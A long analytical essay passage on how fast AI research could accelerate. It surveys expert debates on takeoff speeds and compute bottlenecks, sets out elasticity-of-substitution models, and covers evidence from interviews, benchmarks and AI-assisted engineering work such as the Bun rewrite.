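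Of the recent examples, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most directly about Go. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players, contained only a little new technology and still broke the trend in playing strength. Christiano attributed the jump to increased spending, since a single programmer could set the state of the art before a large laboratory began working on the game. He thought the jump was worth only a few years of ordinary progress. He argued that things are generally easier to improve when people haven't spent much on them, and he expected companies to invest trillions of dollars in AI before it became powerful enough to take over. Yudkowsky objected that the decisive system might lie on a "weird outskirt" of this well-funded field, where hardly anyone had invested.

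Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to appear in that outskirt. Christiano's rule makes a sudden jump in LLMs unlikely, but it allows one in an approach that a few researchers are testing on toy models. It also suggests that the jump would come when a big company started spending on the approach, as DeepMind did with Go, rather than from a small group with a few chips. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute, puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about a third.

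Greenblatt thinks Christiano's argument also applies to new approaches. A weak version of brain-like AI could be combined with LLMs and add to existing trends. He expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He estimates that takeoff will take six months to a few years, with some probability of a decade, and says this estimate doesn't depend much on LLMs being the path to superintelligence.

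Greenblatt also thinks developers would add imitation. The brain doesn't learn by copying billions of pages of text, but a brain-like AI might do better if it did, and it would then become useful at a lower level of general ability. Byrnes suspects that imitation would get in the way. In his example, when Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she asks what he means. If a module in her brain made her repeat his words in the same situation, she would probably learn less. It is useful for her to predict what Bob would say without having to say it herself. Greenblatt answered that LLMs trained on random code get better at many other things, so they must be doing more than repeating. His argument also covers any method that uses human data, whether or not the brain's own algorithm could use that data directly.

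This disagreement matters more than most of the others because Byrnes's argument depends on the new AI being useless until it is nearly finished. If human data can make a half-finished version useful, people will notice it and pay for it while much of the research remains. Byrnes answers that such a mixture of human data and unfinished AI would be no better than an LLM. In that case it wouldn't have passed his threshold, and the 0 to 30 person-years wouldn't have begun.

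### Many small insights

The economist Robin Hanson has a different reason to expect a long stretch of late work. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on their shared blog, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), he imagined a company called UberTool that plans to keep using its tools to improve those same tools until it can take over the world. The closest real example he knew of was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart described how computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They were years ahead of everyone else and had the tools that should have made them better at making tools. But they didn't become radically more productive, and by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding.

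Hanson didn't think Engelbart had missed a key insight, and he doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users. Hanson listed "lumpy design" among the things that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest. The more quality depends on a few crucial choices, the bigger the winner's lead can be. A single discovery won't put anyone far ahead if quality depends on thousands of small choices.

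Hanson had made a similar argument ten years earlier, in a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in a mailing-list reply. If most progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights, Hanson wrote, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else, which he said was clearly not the case. His view hasn't changed much since. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he thinks academics tend to reduce their subjects to simple essences, while organisms and industries improve through lots of little things. He thinks research on human uniqueness points to several modest improvements in the brain. Examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system could change his mind.

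The history of AI since 2008 supports parts of both positions. Hanson had been sympathetic to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective that tries to score the debate, judges Yudkowsky obviously right that Cyc wasn't promising, and notes that modern AI systems don't need its contents. They learn common-sense knowledge from data. The research funder Open Philanthropy (2016) had suggested to Hanson that a very capable AI might be extremely complex inside, but that a few learning algorithms could produce all of that complexity. A reader of the retrospective remembered Hanson's model as implying that each skill would need custom engineering, in which case deep learning shouldn't have worked at all.

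Hanson's view has held up better on how the learning algorithms themselves improve. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Lex Fridman in an interview that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways rather than a few big ones. One reader objected that the key idea behind the transformer was very simple and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in having much more compute, but conceded that this took a lot of engineering. So a few ideas were enough to replace the hand-written knowledge, which supports Byrnes's claim that nobody will have to engineer each skill separately, but getting the most out of those ideas has taken many people many years.

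The number of small improvements that went into LLMs is hard to establish. Byrnes asked Greenblatt for a list of the changes since 2019 that let developers get the same results with less compute. Greenblatt suggested a technical paper on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, but said that much of the knowledge was proprietary and that nobody outside the companies had a good account of progress since GPT-3.

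### Short recipes and long searches

Hanson's one-page test assumes that a short recipe is easy to use once someone has written it down. In a comment on Byrnes, Greenblatt distinguishes the length of the recipe from the length of the search. He wrote that the core of a modern LLM would fit into a 30-page guide, but that it still took many years of research to get where we are now. We can therefore infer little from a core's simplicity about how much research it takes to get good results from it.

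Byrnes agrees that simple things can be hard to find. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved math problem, may have an elegant proof that nobody has found. Researchers were confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. But in these examples the hard work comes before the discovery, and he says the same will be true of brain-like AI.

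LLMs are a counterexample to that order, since they became impressive and then improved for years. Byrnes explains that imitation made them impressive early, while they still lacked most of what makes people intelligent. His conclusion therefore requires both that the core be simple and that the new AI have no such shortcut, and he and Greenblatt had already failed to agree on the second point.

Another commenter asked how many separate innovations the brain relies on. Evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful on its own (or at least not harmful), so it probably didn't produce an algorithm that does nothing until every part is in place. Suppose there are 20 innovations, each hard to discover and each making its owner somewhat smarter. The genome is easily large enough for that. Researchers might find a few of them and have an early form of general AI, perhaps one that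 is very expensive to run or works about as well as an unskilled person. Finding the rest could take much longer. The commenter admitted that one innovation might provide most of the benefit, in which case the argument fails.

The amount of work left after the first impressive system depends on how many of the 20 that system needs. If each takes five person-years to find, all 20 take 100. A system that needs five of them leaves 75 person-years of work, and one that needs 19 leaves five person-years. The remaining work stays within Byrnes's upper limit of 30 person-years only if the system needs at least 14.

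Byrnes replied that brain-like AI would indeed work badly before it worked well, but would impress people only when it was almost finished. An AI missing one of the brain's essential parts would not reach superintelligence, but it also couldn't do anything that LLMs can't. He doubted that developers could gain much by adding individual parts to LLMs. He thought the cortex was the crucial part, and that LLM researchers already knew about the other useful ones, such as learning from rewards.

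A third participant pointed out that people copying a design don't have to follow the order in which it evolved. Engineers developed the modern steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but if you copy a modern one piece by piece, it probably won't run until you add the last piece. Rat brains may even use all the fundamental ideas behind human intelligence. If so, evolution still had to supply a larger brain with oxygen and protect it from cancer to get from rats to humans, whereas an AI researcher could scale up by changing one number and buying more chips.

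The commenter's argument shows that partial versions of the brain were useful to the animals that had them, but not that one would be useful to a company that already has LLMs. As LLMs improve, a new kind of AI needs more of its parts before it can do anything they can't. That makes Byrnes's small number easier to believe, but partly because the first impressive system now has to be closer to the finished one. Researchers still have to do the work that once came after the first impressive result, but they now have to do it beforehand.

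### What Go suggests

AlphaZero is Byrnes's best example of a system that took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. Greenblatt tried to measure the distance between those two levels in standard deviations of skill, treating Go players as a population of 100,000 to one million. He put a skilled player about 2 standard deviations above the middle of this population and a program far better than any human about 7.5 above it, or 3 above the best player.

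Greenblatt's main data came from one training run of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go purely by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40, it went from roughly the strength of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations for less than three times the compute, or about 4 for a tenfold increase. But comparing two points in the same run can overstate the rate of progress, partly because the same model size doesn't suit both. Greenblatt settled on 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and estimated that going from skilled human to far superhuman takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase at the point where systems match the best people.

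| Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Compute needed to go from 2 to 7.5 |
|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times as much |
| 2 standard deviations | 560 times as much |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000 times as much |

(The last row assumes that the lower rate holds over the whole distance, which Greenblatt doesn't claim.)

If the algorithm stays the same, a developer can cover the distance by buying chips, and the research may take close to zero person-years. The cost depends on how much compute the first impressive system uses. One reader of Byrnes's essay put the price of 3 × 10^23 operations at about $200,000 in 2025. At that price, the 2 × 10^22 operations that Byrnes thinks might be enough for human-level AI would cost about $13,000. A run 300 times as large would cost about $4 million, which a small company could pay, and one 38,000 times as large would cost about $500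 million, which a large AI company could pay. But if the first impressive system already fills the biggest data centre in the world, nobody can multiply its compute by 300, and most of the gain has to come from better algorithms. In that case, Go gives no reason to expect the remaining research to be short.

Greenblatt also pointed out that computers took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. Before AlphaZero, programs that used human games and rules of thumb already played quite well. Byrnes answered that those programs correspond to LLMs, while AlphaGo and its successors correspond to the new kind of AI. He said that LLMs are in the human range at many things today, as the older programs were at Go, and that something different will overtake them.

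Greenblatt thought this comparison undermined Byrnes's scenario, because it implies that LLMs will first do a substantial part of human work and that the new AI will then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast amounts of compute. Byrnes had already called the analogy imperfect. He expects LLMs to remain research tools, like programming libraries. They have since come to write most of the code at some AI companies, which is more than a library does but isn't the same as finding a new paradigm. If they do help to find one, cheap research labour will mainly affect the stage that Byrnes considers longest, the search before anything impressive happens.

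## The view that experiments, not researchers, limit late progress

Byrnes, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagree about how much research remains, but they all measure it in researchers' time. A sceptic can accept any of their figures and still expect slow progress, because much of the remaining work is running experiments. An experiment occupies chips for hours or weeks, and a faster researcher still has to wait for the result.

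Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion is possible, but he has also set out the case against it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), he imagines a sceptic who argues that nobody can tell whether a machine learning idea works without testing it, and that tests take compute. Good staff can make better use of the compute, but once every experiment is as informative as it can be, more staff add nothing. Since improvements get harder to find, each one then takes more experiments than the last, so progress on a fixed number of chips slows. On this view, research is back-loaded by step, but later steps need more compute, which automation doesn't make cheap.

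Later improvements may also need larger experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes research by Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab, which found, roughly, that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate. If that remains true, an enormous automated workforce would find small gains quickly but would still have to wait for large experiments to find the big ones.

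### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee of their company replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast. This would give the company 900 times as much labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, with enough extra compute to run the copies.

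The researchers estimated how long several years' worth of AI progress would take in this scenario. The second column of the table gives these estimates as speed-ups. The other columns give their guesses about how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if no experiment had bugs, if all experiments were better designed, or if the copies used smaller ones wherever possible.

| Researcher | Overall pace | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments |
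|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than fixing bugs | More than fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 1.05 times | 1.1 to 1.15 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times |

Even the highest estimate of the overall pace, 20 times, is far below 900. Most of the researchers said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said experiments already had to wait for chips. Another could list many things to improve, from the choice of training data to the numerical precision of the calculations, but said testing them would still take compute.

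They expected small experiments to gain the most, because writing the code is usually the slowest part. Bugs waste less time in big experiments, because teams generally try those experiments at a small scale first. But the results of small experiments can be misleading. One researcher gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2.

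Some work needs little compute. The researchers mentioned better prompts, better software around a model, and fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further for a particular use. One of them thought a shortage of talent held back fine-tuning more than a shortage of chips did. Much of this work is later-stage engineering, so cheap labour could make a lot of it worthwhile even if experiments limit the search for new methods.

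The interviews show where people who run these experiments expect the delays to come from. They don't establish how large the speed-up would be, because the interviewers spoke to only five people, all of whom they already knew, and the estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. The interviewees also gave their estimates before AI agents could do much research. Forethought thinks its interviewees are most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

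### Lambert's frictions

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI systems already help build their successors. He expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential, because friction uses up more of the gain as companies add agents and compute.

One reason is that AI can automate too narrow a range of research. Agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on test data, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful to people. The best researchers make many ideas work together without spoiling any of them. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the work done on a model after its initial training, lies in getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, so the difficulty is concentrated in the final steps of improvement. Cheap AI labour could supply long, patient tuning, but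 Lambert thinks the work depends more on intuition and on managing complexity.

Lambert also expects little benefit from running very many agents. A researcher can find useful work for three or four, but hardly anyone could think of 300 to 400 tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to find the same solutions. He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design which says that speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time. In the earlier example, a day's thought is followed by a one-day experiment, so faster thinking could at most double the pace.

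Finally, people have to decide how to allocate the chips, which Lambert considers a minor friction. In an earlier reply to *AI 2027*, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he doubted that companies short of compute would let AI researchers use billions of dollars' worth of it without restriction. He also thought that AI progress was too closely tied to growth in compute to become self-sustaining. He suggested that one sign he was right would be companies spending a falling share of their compute on research and a rising share on serving customers.

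Much of Lambert's argument is about AI systems that have poor judgement and rely on people for direction. Systems that matched the best researchers could think of their own tasks and would have the intuition that he considers scarce. They would still have to wait for experiments, so his point about experiments applies best to full automation.

### A formula with two inputs

Economists describe limits like this with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. The usual one for this debate calculates research effort, F, from labour, L, and experiment compute, K:

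F = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

F then replaces L in Jones's equation. The weight γ (gamma), which is between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. If we measure L and K as multiples of today's amounts, F is 1 today.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily labour can replace experiment compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will increase its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

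When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress, so if compute stays fixed, F can't rise above a certain level however much labour the company adds. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ). F then has no ceiling, but with equal weights each doubling of labour raises it by only 41%. When σ is above 1, labour replaces compute well enough that F eventually grows in proportion to labour.

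An estimate posted on an online forum gives some numbers to try. It imagines a company that can run 15,000 AI researchers at 60 times human speed, all as good as the best people. The company's human staff are worth about 600 such people. The estimate uses an exponent of 0.55 to allow for the inefficiency of working in parallel, so the increase in labour is:

(15,000/600)^0.55 × 60 ≈ 350

With σ = 1 and equal weights, research goes √350 ≈ 19 times faster. The forum estimate doesn't consider other values of σ, but the same formula gives the answers. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and

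F = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/350) ≈ 1.99

With unlimited labour, the second term in the brackets disappears and F reaches 2, which is another instance of Amdahl's law. The table gives results for several values of σ, all with equal weights and fixed experiment compute.

| σ | Speed with 350 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 4 times | 5 times |
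| 0.83 | 8 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 19 times | No limit |
| 2 | 97 times | No limit |

The weights matter too. If compute has a weight of two thirds and σ is 1, the speed-up falls from 19 to 7.

Sceptics often take σ from studies of other industries. The research institute Epoch AI has cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson was told that economists' estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit the speed-up to between 2 and 100 times. He points out that the ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies only about twofold, while automation could change the ratio of labour to compute by a factor of many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones.

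Whether progress can accelerate without more chips also depends on σ. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as before. If σ equals 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ). If σ is below 1, sustained acceleration requires β to be negative, which means that improvements get easier to find. A human team of fixed size would then accelerate too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

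Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that compute takes up 59 to 75% of research spending at a frontier company. In a competitive market, this share would equal γ. Even in the middle case, with γ at two thirds, r has to exceed 3, and all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are below 2. Chan and colleagues rely on these estimates for diminishing returns, but treat compute as a separate question, on which they call the evidence mixed.

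Some other models leave out experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour, and explicitly excludes the conditions under which a shortage of experiment compute would prevent acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues include experiment compute in an extended version of their model, where it weakens the feedback from better AI to better algorithms if research labour and experiment compute are hard to substitute for each other.

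### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research. They then checked how the ratio of compute to labour changed as labour became more expensive relative to compute. A strong response in this ratio means that σ is high.

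They estimated σ in two ways. The first treats all research compute as equally useful. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, so it divides research compute by the compute used for training. The first gives an estimate of 2.58 and the second gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

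Random error doesn't explain the difference. With a generous allowance for bad data, the estimate based on compute ranges from about 1.3 to 3.9 (two standard errors on either side). The top of the range for the estimate based on frontier experiments is 0.7.

A hypothetical example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond very strongly, using 100 times as much of it per employee. That gives σ = 2. But suppose the largest training runs also grow 100-fold. A frontier-sized experiment then takes 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 10 times as much as before. Companies still run the same number of these experiments per employee despite the higher price, which gives σ = 0.

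Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right. The data for raw compute are somewhat better. But if only raw compute mattered, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, yet doing so changes it completely.

The estimate based on frontier experiments has a serious weakness, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They knew from a press report that OpenAI spent about a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments that a company can run. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if that number in fact changed a lot. The study shows that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, but it can't establish whether they do.

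### Getting more from each experiment

People who expect fast progress reply that good researchers need less compute to learn the same thing. They might do this in several ways, and the most direct evidence is for choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems design experiments and interpret the results. The system under test was not allowed to write code. It described each experiment to a separate AI coder, which was the same for every system tested, then read the report and decided what to try next.

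Jaffe and Sherburn tested AI systems on eight unpublished AI research tasks, each limited to 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip. They recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. The strongest system, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

In the formula, running experiments 2.3 times as efficiently has the same effect as having 2.3 times as much experiment compute. If σ is 0.5, this raises the limit on progress from 2 to 4.6 times today's speed. A single gain like this still leaves a limit, so efficiency has to keep rising for progress to keep accelerating. Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

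But the quality of the AI systems' final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no acceleration. The systems are getting much faster at matching an expert's result, while their lead in final quality grows more slowly. The tasks also give quick feedback and fit on one chip. An experiment that occupies thousands of chips for weeks allows fewer attempts, and we don't know whether the same skill would save as much compute there.

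*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test that varied the hardware instead. OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research tasks with eight H100s in place of slower chips. An automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, which suggests that poor experiment design limited the agent more than compute did. This is evidence that experiments don't limit the progress of weak researchers, but we can't infer much from it about a company with an unlimited supply of excellent researchers.

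The evidence for gains from removing bugs is much weaker. It consists mainly of guesses, such as those in the Forethought interviews, which range from 5% to fivefold.

Running smaller experiments could save far more compute. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model as a multiplier. If researchers can predict how an idea will work at full size from a test a thousandth as large, they can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. But if the fraction stays at a thousandth, each test still grows along with the largest models, and the condition for acceleration doesn't change. Automated researchers would have to keep finding ways to make the fraction smaller. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and might get better at it, but that they may also learn little from small experiments about what works in much larger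 models. They say we need more data to settle this.

Davidson adds that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then grow in proportion to A, and so does F. With this change, Jones's equation again gives the condition r > 1, whatever the value of σ.

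This would remove most of the problem, but only if experiments at a fixed level of capability remain useful. If a company uses each efficiency gain to train a more capable model, and has to test ideas on models nearly as capable, its experiments grow too and cancel out the gain. The company could instead keep its models at the same level for a while and make them cheaper, which would give it more researchers but not smarter ones.

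### What past growth in compute can tell us

The formula makes Greenblatt's point about the growth in compute since AlexNet more precise. A commenter on Davidson's post estimated that compute had grown about 100-million-fold, and the labour going into frontier research 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If σ were 0.5 and the two inputs had started out equally important, only labour would now limit research. A sensible company would then spend about 0.01% of its research budget on compute, or less, but companies actually spend more than half.

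This is good evidence that labour and raw compute aren't such poor substitutes, unless compute was overwhelmingly scarce at the start. But it doesn't rule out a low σ between labour and frontier-sized experiments. Davidson guesses that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run has stayed about the same or fallen slightly over the past decade, while labour grew perhaps tenfold after allowing for duplication and less skilled hires. With such a small change in the ratio of labour to experiments, the two could be poor substitutes and still both be worth paying for.

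Davidson had also argued against the sceptics that, because training runs have grown, the world can run considerably fewer frontier-sized experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he thinks it hasn't. Another commenter replied that a single company could have kept its number of fairly large experiments steady as its budget grew. For example, a company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still put the same share of its compute into tests a thousandth the size of the model's training run.

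Rapid growth in compute may also hide how far labour could replace it. Companies that expect many more chips next year have little reason to work out how to do without them. Davidson notes that economists find higher values of σ over longer periods, and cites Jones's explanation. If a factory suddenly doubles its staff, people get in one another's way at the same machines, but over the years the company redesigns production to make good use of the extra workers. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could redesign their own work in days or weeks. This is plausible, but nobody has observed it, because no company has had abundant expert labour and a fixed supply of chips. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

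Davidson's best guess, which he says he put together quickly, is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. He also thinks the exact value of σ within this range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the forum example, where labour grows only 350-fold, lowering σ from 1 to 0.83 reduces the speed-up from 19 times to 8.

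## Which engineering becomes worth doing when research labour is cheap

Even if experiments limit the search for new methods, cheap labour could make it worthwhile to do a lot of engineering that companies now leave undone. A company takes on a task when it expects the result to be worth more than the work costs. When labour gets cheaper, tasks that used to be slightly too expensive become worthwhile. Each added task is worth less per unit of labour than any the company was already doing, or the company would have been doing it too.

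Whether an engineering project is worth doing depends on the size of the company as well as the price of labour. In the earlier example, saving 1% of a $10 million computing bill didn't cover the $200,000 cost of six months of an engineer's time. On a $1 billion bill, the same 1% is worth $10 million a year. The biggest AI companies gain the most from each percentage point, so they have probably made the larger savings already.

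Cheap labour would let these companies pursue much smaller savings. Suppose one operation in the training code uses 0.01% of the $1 billion bill, and an engineer could cut its running time by 20% in six months. That would save only $20,000 a year, while the engineer's time would cost about $200,000, so nobody does it. If labour became 30 times cheaper, the job would cost about $6,700 and be worth doing.

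Low-level optimisation like this is an obvious candidate for cheap labour. Another is rewriting a whole system in a language or design that prevents a common kind of bug, which can occupy a team for a year or more while users see no benefit. Companies could also build training environments for narrow skills, such as using an accounting program that only a few hundred customers have. Paying an engineer to build one might cost too much, but an AI system could do it for much less, and every copy of the trained model would have the skill.

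Cheap labour may also make it worth repeating failed experiments, but this is less certain. When an experiment fails, the researcher may not know whether the idea was bad or the code had a bug, so a second attempt could occasionally rescue a good idea. But a second attempt also takes compute, which doesn't get cheaper when labour does. If the attempt needs $15,000 of labour and $5,000 of compute, making labour 30 times cheaper lowers the total from $20,000 to $5,500, less than a fourfold reduction.

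### How much the small tasks add up to

The added tasks are each worth less, but there may be a great many of them. To illustrate why their number matters with invented figures, suppose every task takes the same amount of labour and its value is expressed as a multiple of its cost today. Companies currently do every task worth more than 1, and the most valuable is worth 100. If labour becomes 30 times cheaper, tasks worth between 1/30 and 1 become worthwhile too.

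Suppose the number of tasks worth at least x falls roughly as x^−α. The exponent α (alpha) determines how fast the number of tasks grows as we include less valuable ones. If α is 0.5, there are about twice as many tasks at a quarter of the value, so together they are worth half as much. If α is 1.5, there are about eight times as many, so together they are worth twice as much.

The total value of the tasks worth between a and b is proportional to the integral of x^−α from a to b. For α = 0.5, this is proportional to √b − √a. Today's tasks total √100 − √1 = 9 and the added ones √1 − √(1/30) = 0.82, so the added tasks raise the total by 9%. For α = 1.5, the integral is proportional to 1/√a − 1/√b. Today's tasks then total 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 and the added ones √30 − 1 = 4.48, so the added tasks are worth about five times as much as today's.

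| α | Tasks added, relative to today's number | Value added, relative to today's total | Value added if labour were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 times | 9% | 11% |
| 1 | 29 times | 74% | No limit |
| 1.5 | 163 times | 5 times | No limit |

If α is 0.5, the company does six times as many tasks for 9% more value, so counting finished tasks would greatly exaggerate the gain. Even free labour would add little more value, because the company had already done nearly all the tasks that mattered.

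Nobody has measured α for AI engineering, but changes in spending provide some evidence about it. A company in this example spends about 5.5 times as much on engineering after the price falls if α is 1.5, because the number of worthwhile tasks grows faster than the price drops, and about a fifth as much as before if α is 0.5. So if companies with stable budgets and goals spend more on labour when it gets cheaper, that suggests they have many worthwhile small tasks.

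The example treats tasks as independent, but they often affect one another. If one engineer removes an operation from a program, any work on making that operation faster is wasted. A rewrite can instead make a hundred later improvements easier.

A company also can't save more than it spends. If today's tasks save 20% of a computing bill, additional tasks worth five times as much would bring the total saving to 120%. A tail of small cost-cutting tasks with α = 1.5 therefore can't continue indefinitely. This limit doesn't apply to work that makes a model more capable, because the gain can exceed the original budget.

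Labour is rarely the only cost. Suppose 10% of a task's cost pays a person to check the result, and only the other 90% becomes 30 times cheaper. The total cost then falls less than eightfold and, with α = 1.5, the added tasks are worth about twice today's total rather than five times.

AI labour also needs chips that could otherwise run experiments, which matters most if labour is a poor substitute for experiment compute. An estimate from around the start of 2025 put the cost of running 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at about $400,000 a year if each worked a quarter of the time. That is cheap compared with the roughly $35 million spent by a researcher who uses 2,000 chips all year at $2 an hour per chip. Another $400,000 would give each agent roughly one H100 chip to use while it waits for results, but it isn't clear that 50 researchers with one chip each would get more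 out of their chips than a few excellent researchers sharing a big cluster.

### Why companies haven't already hired the engineers

AI companies have enormous amounts of money, so a sceptic might ask why they haven't hired more engineers if more engineering would speed up their research. In an online debate around the start of 2025, one sceptic argued that the market for mid-level engineers must already be saturated. Academic and open-source researchers also try out many ideas at no cost to the companies, and coding tools had already made simple programming faster.

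Companies can't speed up a project just by hiring more people, since ten engineers probably can't finish one engineer's ten-day job in one day. Larger teams also need more coordination. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 100 has 4,950. Companies can also start and stop AI workers as needed.

Good engineers are also scarce. AI companies compete hard for people who can program quickly and well, and seem to want them about as much as they want research scientists. Academics and open-source programmers don't replace these people, because they can't work on a company's private code or use its chips.

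The price argument is another reply to the sceptic. A company that keeps hiring until one more engineer would barely earn back their salary has still left undone everything worth less than that. The sceptic's market could therefore be saturated at $400,000 a year and still have a huge number of tasks worth doing at $13,000. We can infer from current hiring roughly what the next task is worth, but very little about how many less valuable tasks remain.

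The sceptic had a better argument about how much these tasks would matter. He divided the labour in AI research into routine programming, harder system design, new ideas, and decisions about which ideas to pursue. Faster programming gets results to senior researchers sooner, but doesn't make them think faster. A method that works in a small test may also conflict with dozens of others in a large system, and resolving those conflicts takes someone who understands the whole system. He accepted that AI might double the productivity of human labour in research, but not that it could increase it tenfold.

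His opponent answered that engineering makes up most of the labour, and that people with relevant experience usually consider fast execution at least about as important as taste. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly describes most AI progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, with major new ideas arriving years apart. Anthropic sells AI engineering, which may bias its account, but it also knows better than outsiders how its staff spend their time.

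The debate is partly out of date. The sceptic thought AI systems were still terrible at working on their own, but they have since improved a great deal. In May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks the company's staff gave it, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another Claude model judged whether the tasks succeeded. The sceptic's point about deciding what to pursue holds up better, since Anthropic itself reports large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals.

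### Work that nobody would have paid for

Anthropic gives one example that fits the price argument closely. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to the company's software, which reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, mostly because understanding other people's bugs is slow. At $400,000 a year, that would be $1.6 million of labour. Anthropic says its staff also use Claude to build exploratory tools and do long-postponed cleanup.

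A better-documented example is the rewriting of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and is used by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had persistent crashes and memory leaks, many of which Rust's compiler would have caught before the program ran.

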